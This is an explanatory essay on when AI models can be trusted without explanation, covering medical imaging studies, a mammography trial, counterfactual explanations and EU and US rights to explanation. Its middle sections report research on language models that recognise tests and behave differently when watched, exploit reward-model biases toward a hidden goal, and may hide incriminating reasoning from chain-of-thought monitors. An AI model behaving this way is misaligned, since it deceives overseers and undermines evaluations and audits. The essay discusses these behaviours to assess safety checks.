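Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London uses this example to argue that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, and that an accurate, well-tested model can deserve the same acceptance. If hospitals chose a less accurate model to get explanations, patients would be worse off.

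A convincing mechanism can also be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam apply similar reasoning to AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They doubt that post-hoc methods can show a doctor whether a particular prediction is right, and recommend thorough testing instead. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want qualified experts to certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The philosopher Juan Durán holds a more general version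 of this view. As Oh summarises it, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain how the process works.

The main objections to relying on a model that nobody can explain concern safety and accountability. Good test results show only that the model works under the test conditions, and someone who doesn't know what it relies on can't tell when those conditions have changed in a way that matters. A person harmed by the model may also be entitled to a reason for her result, and the model's success with other people doesn't provide one. The accountability objection applies even to very reliable models, and its strength depends partly on the law.

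The safety objection applies less to aspirin than to an image classifier, which weakens the comparison between them. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and human biology varies little between hospitals. But a classifier's input can vary with the scanner, the image-processing software and how staff position the patient.

### X-rays that revealed where they came from

In 2020, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and other scans, and many seemed extremely accurate. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as several published systems and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

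Their first dataset resembled the ones used to build the published systems. Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from various websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second dataset was more carefully matched, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain.

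DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive X-ray than to a random negative one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. On new X-rays from the sources used in training, this probability was above 0.99 for both datasets. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the probability fell to 0.76 and 0.70, and even the smaller fall removed about half of the network's advantage over guessing.

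Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not fully explain it.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers drew heat maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows added for publication, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained other networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and these changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs.

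Finally, they edited the X-rays by hand. When they replaced the marker on one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the estimate more.

The test on other hospitals' X-rays revealed the fault without any explanation of the networks, which supports the case for testing, but it could not have revealed every shortcut. The networks also responded to the position of the patient's shoulders, and positive and negative X-rays differed in positioning in both datasets. A network that relied on this difference would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals, and that accuracy would be mistaken for success. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

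Their study justifies requiring a search for shortcuts, but heat maps are only one way to search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. A heat map would be a poor way to discover a slight difference in the sharpness of a whole image. The researchers instead used networks that each detect one suspected property, and checked whether those networks could separate the positive images from the negative ones. They found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

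People who know how a dataset was put together can predict some shortcuts without examining a model. In a Physics World article about their study, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative X-rays. Janizek says that changing a network's design had little effect on its performance, while improving the data had a large effect.

### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

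One apparently simple check is whether a heat map highlights the part of the X-ray that a radiologist would point to. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) ran this check in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, using seven attribution methods and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

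The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area inside both outlines by the area inside either. If a radiologist marks 100 small squares, a heat map marks 300, and 80 are in both, the overlap is 80/320, or 0.25. They also recorded a less demanding measure, the hit rate, which is how often the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Even so, its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as we might expect from its coarse grid.

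The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most puzzling. The network was very good at detecting these devices, scoring 0.969 on the measure that DeGrave and colleagues used. Yet when it correctly reported a device, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have misrepresented which parts of the X-ray the network relied on, or the network may have recognised devices partly from something else, such as the way very ill patients lie. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the method explains the mismatch.

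Agreement with radiologists therefore measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map should disagree with the radiologists. A map that highlights the right part of the lung is limited evidence that the network is sound, because the network might be responding to the sharpness of the image there.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

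Unlike the studies of chest X-rays, the Swedish MASAI trial measured what happened to patients when hospitals used a model, in this case for breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other, a neural network scored each mammogram first. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

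*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, for almost 106,000 women who entered in 2021 and 2022. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the detection rates and the change in workload from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

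| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The researchers aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. They succeeded, because the ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, and the upper limit is below 1.20. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The "12% reduction" in some news coverage is a difference of about 11 women, roughly 82 with AI and 93 without, which chance could easily explain.

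The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some of these might have become dangerous later, and others might never have done any harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but it is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

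In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the trial but lists other limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity.

The trial gives a screening programme like Sweden's good reason to rely on the network in the same way, even without an explanation of any score. The network might be using a shortcut that worked well enough for real patients during the trial but might stop working if a clinic replaced its machines. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the network could safely work alone.

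### What a good explanation leaves open about the disease

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of the mammography network should not be treated as a discovery about breast cancer, however reliable the network is. Reliability tests compare the model's outputs with what happened to patients, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model reaches its answer with how the disease works.

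The accurate, readable pneumonia model is a clear example. Asthma really did lower a patient's score, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

In that case, doctors already knew enough to notice the problem. Oh and Jin describe a harder case, based on the positioning of patients in the COVID-19 X-rays. Suppose one model responds to diseased lungs and another to positioning, and sick and healthy patients are positioned differently in every hospital where anyone can test. The two models will make identical predictions, so their test results will be identical too. Adding another hospital doesn't help, because researchers learn nothing new if the link between positioning and disease holds there, and if the link breaks, the problem becomes visible and this was not a hard case after all.

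A single X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to distinguish the model that uses the lungs from the model that uses positioning. No such X-ray will turn up by chance, so researchers would have to edit one or find a ward that positions everyone in the same way. A faithful explanation could also show which feature each model uses. All of these methods require someone to know already that the lungs are relevant to the disease and positioning is not.

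Oh and Jin argue that the gap would remain even for a model that used no shortcuts and was never wrong, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The networks that added numbers by the Clock and Pizza methods both gave perfect answers. Researchers would not learn how children add from a faithful account of either network.

One possible reply is to build medical knowledge into a model, so that it can only use causes doctors recognise. Its explanation might then be true of the disease, but only because the developers put that knowledge in, not because the model discovered it.

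Oh and Jin do accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test, as the heat maps of pancreatic tissue did in the diabetes study. They also accept that a model's good record can justify believing its predictions without knowing how it makes them. Their argument is therefore compatible with London's.

What people use the prediction for does matter. The pneumonia model's predictions held only under the care that patients were already receiving, so a hospital could not use them to decide who needed that care. MASAI avoided this problem by comparing outcomes when clinics used the network with outcomes when they didn't, a comparison that testing predictions on old records cannot provide.

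### Why a clean test record means less for a language model

The mammography network has one task, and the cancers it misses usually become apparent. A general-purpose language model may write software, give medical advice or control other programs, and no trial can include a representative sample of what people will ask it to do.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 3 in 10,000. This may be acceptable for a tool that suggests recipes. But a model used a million times a day could still fail up to 300 times daily, which would be far too many if each failure were a serious security breach. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

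This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A drug cannot recognise a clinical trial, but a language model may pick up on signs that it is in a test, such as an implausible story or an email address that looks made up. Suppose a model recognises 95% of those 10,000 tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 500 show how it behaves in use, so the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognises every test, the results may provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

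Evidence from inside a model can help show whether its good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with that model, reported that the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. An ordinary test could not have shown this, because it can't distinguish good behaviour that depends on recognising the test from good behaviour that doesn't. The method is still uncertain, because suppressing a representation may disrupt other parts of the computation and the researchers may not have found every relevant representation.

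### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden fault in a language model. They deliberately trained the model to pursue an unwanted goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. The model also exploited others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just the rewarded behaviors.

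Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

This is encouraging evidence that auditors with full access can find a hidden goal, and a reason for developers to give outside auditors more than chat access. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data also contained documents about the biases that the model exploited, and a goal that developed by accident might leave no such evidence.

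The teams were looking for a fault that existed. When an auditor examines a new model and finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. One reproducible example that other people can check is enough to show that a fault exists, but no single observation can show that a model has none.

A clean audit should reassure us more if the audit was likely to find any fault that existed. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit detects such goals 75% of the time without false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. If the audit detected 99% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 0.25%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for goals they plant, but they don't know how closely these resemble goals that arise by accident.

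### How much to expect from looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for audits with a very high detection rate that, like an MRI scan, could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He wants interpretability to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027. His argument is strongest when a model might be hiding something, because its behaviour is then least informative and a method that doesn't depend on its cooperation would be extremely valuable.

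Nanda replied to this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that current approaches will ever give high confidence that a model is safe, because the tools miss things and nobody can tell how much. He still thinks the research is worth doing, and recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

Nanda's objection still applies to later tools. The Jacobian lens, for example, can also miss concepts that affect a model's answer. Amodei could reply that his target date has not yet passed. For now, it seems reasonable to stop a release if auditors find and confirm a fault inside a model, but not to drop other precautions if they find none.

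Using several checks is much better than using one only if they fail in different cases. Three checks that each miss 20% of faults will all miss only 0.8% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults. A model that can recognise tests may also be better at keeping incriminating statements out of its chain of thought, so tests and chain-of-thought monitoring may fail together. Checks on the model's activations might fail in different cases, which is a good reason to use them even if they are no more accurate than the other two.

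### Testing, monitoring and explanation

Testing estimates how often a model fails under particular conditions, which neither a heat map nor a list of internal features can do. Testing is the best basis for relying on a model when the task is narrow, the test resembles real use and people can find out which answers were wrong. Breast screening meets these three conditions fairly well, but an AI agent with broad access to a company's computers does not, so its developer has more reason to limit what the agent can do.

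Monitoring can detect changes after testing ends, but some failures show up much sooner than others. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 2.2% of women in MASAI's AI group were called back for further examination, according to an interim analysis. At that rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would recall about 18 a month. If a software update doubled that number, staff would probably notice within a month or two. If the update instead doubled the number of missed cancers, the clinic would expect about 31 interval cancers among those 10,000 women rather than about 16, and it could take two years for all of them to appear.

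When a language model controls other programs, monitoring can sometimes prevent harm. For example, software can block an attempt to delete a database until a person approves it. Monitoring works less well for bad advice or a subtle flaw in code, which may look like any other output.

Explanation is most useful for deciding what to test or monitor next. If a map highlighted the markers on a clinic's mammograms, the clinic would learn little about its network's error rate, but it would have a reason to retest the network before changing how its staff label images.

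## Giving reasons to the person a decision affects

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, named only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the company later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

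*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three reasons a person in CK's position may want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result next time. "Your income was too low" might be enough for her to understand the decision. To contest it, she would need to know which income figure the company used, in case it was wrong. To get a different result, she would need to know how much more income would have been enough.

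### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved her at £45,000. The lender doesn't have to describe how the model works internally, and anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the changed application through it.

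To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for a new input *x*′ that minimises:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the new input, *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, and *d* is the distance between the new input and her actual input, *x*. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The computer raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

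The distance measure has to make changes in pounds comparable with changes in years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and add up the results. If the median absolute deviation for income is £12,000, a rise of £12,000 adds 1 to the distance. This measure also tends to favour changing only a few features, which makes the explanation shorter.

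Suppose a model's score is income divided by £12,000. The applicant earns £30,000, so she scores 2.5. The lender requires 3.75, which corresponds to an income of £45,000. The search returns an income of £39,000 when λ is 1, £44,400 when λ is 10, and £44,940 when λ is 100. The lender would still refuse her at £44,940, so the software should confirm that the model approves the final answer before anyone sends it to her.

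### Two answers at the same distance

Now suppose the score is the larger of two numbers: income divided by £12,000, and length of credit history divided by 4 years. Four years is also the median absolute deviation of credit history length. The applicant has a ten-year history, so both numbers are 2.5. She could reach 3.75 with an income of £45,000 or with a 15-year history. Both counterfactuals are at a distance of 1.25, and no smaller change would work.

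She might be able to find a better-paid job, but she would have to wait five years to lengthen her credit history by five years. A program that returns only one answer could return either of these changes. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, which can produce different answers, and suggest offering people a varied set. A lender could also set the program to exclude changes to features that applicants can't change. That would suit an applicant who wants advice, but not one who wants to contest the decision, because she might object to the weight the lender gives to credit history.

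The explanation also depends on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for the smallest changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the method changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. With the scaled distance, the method didn't change anyone's grades.

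One of the improved explanations showed that a Black student would have received an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. The network's prediction therefore depended on race, which the student could contest. The explanations for white students did not mention race, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. If a lender holds race constant when generating counterfactuals because applicants cannot change it, race will never appear in their explanations.

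### Changing the score without becoming a better borrower

Researchers use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to get a better decision by changing her circumstances. A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the model's output, but that change may not affect whether the person would repay a loan.

Suppose 90% of loan applicants with a monthly phone contract repay, compared with 70% of those with prepaid phones. The lender approves any group with a repayment rate of at least 85%, so it tells refused applicants that a phone contract would have changed the result. If each group has 1,000 people and half of the prepaid group switch to contracts without becoming more likely to repay, the repayment rate among contract holders falls to 1,250 out of 1,500, or 83%. When the lender updates its model, it will refuse all contract holders, including those who had contracts from the start.

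Paying off a debt, by contrast, may improve both the score and the person's ability to repay. The search for a counterfactual can't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the model. It also doesn't account for changes that may cause other changes. If the applicant gets a better-paid job, for instance, her time with her current employer goes back to zero, which may lower her score.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models because, they argue, accurate ones are hard to build and explain to the public, and simple counterfactuals are useful without them. Their argument is most convincing when the record is wrong. An applicant who already earns £45,000, but whose file says £30,000, can have the file corrected without knowing what causes people to repay loans.

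A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the applicant takes a year to raise her income to £45,000 and the lender has meanwhile retrained its model, the new model may require £46,000. Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this because the search looks for the smallest change that works. A lender could quote a higher figure to leave a margin, but some applicants would then do more than they needed to. It could instead promise to honour the original figure for a fixed period.

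The amount of change required may also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard describe research that treats this amount, called the cost of recourse, as a measure of fairness. For example, a lender might approve men and women at the same rate, but refused men might typically need another £2,000 of income to be approved and refused women another £15,000.

### Why advice cannot always be both useful and stable

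*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no method that returns a single set of feature scores can always both provide recourse and meet the seemingly reasonable expectation that similar applicants receive similar advice.

The definitions of recourse and robustness are both lenient. An explanation provides recourse if, whenever a change within the person's reach would give her a good enough result, its scores point in the direction of such a change. The size of the scores doesn't matter. A method is robust if it is continuous, meaning that its scores never jump when the input changes very slightly. The theorem states that, for any reasonable measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. It covers counterfactuals as well as methods such as SHAP, because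 the difference between the counterfactual and the actual input is also a list with one number per feature.

A model that squares its only input shows why a continuous score cannot always tell a user which way to change the input. Suppose she wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move the input by up to 2 in either direction. If the input is above 0.75, only raising it will work. If it is below −0.75, only lowering it will work. Between those values, either will work. A score whose sign gives the direction must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, and a continuous score has to pass through zero somewhere between them. At that point the score gives the user no direction, even though both directions would work.

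The loan applicant's two options create the same difficulty. If she earned slightly more, the nearest counterfactual would be a higher income, and if her credit history were slightly longer, the nearest would be a longer history. For the advice to change gradually from one to the other, it would have to pass through a mixture of the two. But a mixture such as an income of £37,500 and a history of 12.5 years would give her a score of 3.125, and the lender would still refuse her.

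Van Erven ran into this problem when he tried to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card and couldn't work out why it kept being rejected. He and his colleagues built a model that accepts a photograph if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps. Following the maps would not have increased the contrast, but darkening the background would have got the photograph accepted.

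The theorem does not apply to every model. If people can change any feature, the nearest counterfactual provides recourse and is robust whenever the approved cases form a convex set, so that every case on the straight line between any two approved cases is also approved. A linear model meets this condition, but the loan model does not. It approves someone with £45,000 and 10 years, and someone with £30,000 and 15 years, but refuses the applicant halfway between them.

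Fokkema and colleagues expect most models used in practice to have some problem cases, and would put recourse ahead of robustness when the two conflict. They also suggest giving people a set of options, since a set can change gradually even when the single best option changes abruptly. If two similar applicants receive different advice, the lender may therefore have left out an option that both could have used, though it has not necessarily made a mistake.

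### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

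A company that only calculates a score can't avoid these rules by leaving the decision to someone else. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU's highest court ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Even if the model is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her personal data the process used.

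Providing a formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because people could not easily understand either. The judges suggested that a national court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But one counterfactual about income would not tell CK whether the company had also used her age or address, so she would also need a list of the data it used.

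The phrase "actually applied" means that a plausible but false explanation does not satisfy the law. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The judges said that if the company's actual assessment had produced a different result from the one it gave her, it must explain how it reached the actual result.

They did not require the company to give CK everything she would need to check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosing the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores the same calculation had produced over 12 months. With these, she could have tested whether the explanation was consistent with other people's results.

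A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A regulator or judge may therefore see material that would reveal a false explanation, even if the applicant never sees it.

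### Two duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used to assess people for credit, jobs and public benefits. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed, from its deployer, which uses it (for example, a bank that buys a credit model).

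Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions to the deployer must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision based on the system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when an employee made the final decision. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure or where other EU law already provides the same right.

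White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 13 is in Chapter III, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind the providers of these systems.

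Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. On that reading, people can already use Article 86. A deployer could object that the right depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in that chapter. Someone refused credit in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, whose rights the AI Act leaves in place.

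### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. It must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

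The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or how much it would have to change. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The law therefore gives her some help understanding the decision and spotting errors, but it does not guarantee recourse.

The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 70:

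| Factor | Refused applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Credit history | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Card balances | 15 | 20 | 21 |

An applicant's largest shortfall is 12 points for credit history when she is compared with people near the pass mark, but 14 points for income when she is compared with all applicants. A notice that listed both reasons would hide this disagreement, but if a model has 30 inputs and the notice has room for only four, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons she sees.

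These shortfalls equal SHAP scores with the sign reversed when the comparison group supplies the baseline values, because the points add up. For a neural network, the lender would have to estimate the SHAP scores, and they could mislead the applicant about the effect of changing a factor.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also said that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that a lender can't pick the closest reason from a standard checklist if it doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether both circulars are still in effect. Even if they are not, the Act and Regulation B still require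 specific reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

### Which explanation could meet each duty

No single method suits all these duties, and the laws differ in how clearly they require the explanation itself to be accurate.

| Duty | What could meet it | Must the explanation be accurate? | Who might check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A list of the data used, with counterfactuals showing how changes would affect the result | Yes, it must describe what the company actually did | A data protection authority or court, usually after a complaint |
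| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human review, supported by the explanation under Article 15 | It sets no separate standard | The human reviewer, then an authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Test results and instructions, with a readable model or an explanation tool whose limits the provider states | The provider must report the system's accuracy, but Article 13 sets no test of faithfulness | Usually the provider first, then market surveillance authorities |
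| AI Act, Article 86 | A sufficient reason or counterfactual for the model's output, with an account of what staff decided | It must be clear and meaningful, with no stated test of faithfulness | An authority or court, usually after a complaint |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lowest-scoring factors in an additive model, or attribution scores that the lender has validated | Yes, it must give the lender's actual principal reasons | Regulators who examine lenders, or a court |

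Simple points-based models make most of these duties easier to meet, because the lender can read the reasons from the model. With a neural network, a counterfactual is the easiest explanation to verify. An official with access to the lender's model could enter £45,000 instead of £30,000 and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Checking a list of principal reasons takes more work, because the official must first decide which comparison group to use and what counts as a principal reason.

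None of these laws requires a company to run a particular technical test before it sends an explanation. An applicant who suspects her explanation is false usually has to complain before anyone outside the company checks it against the model.
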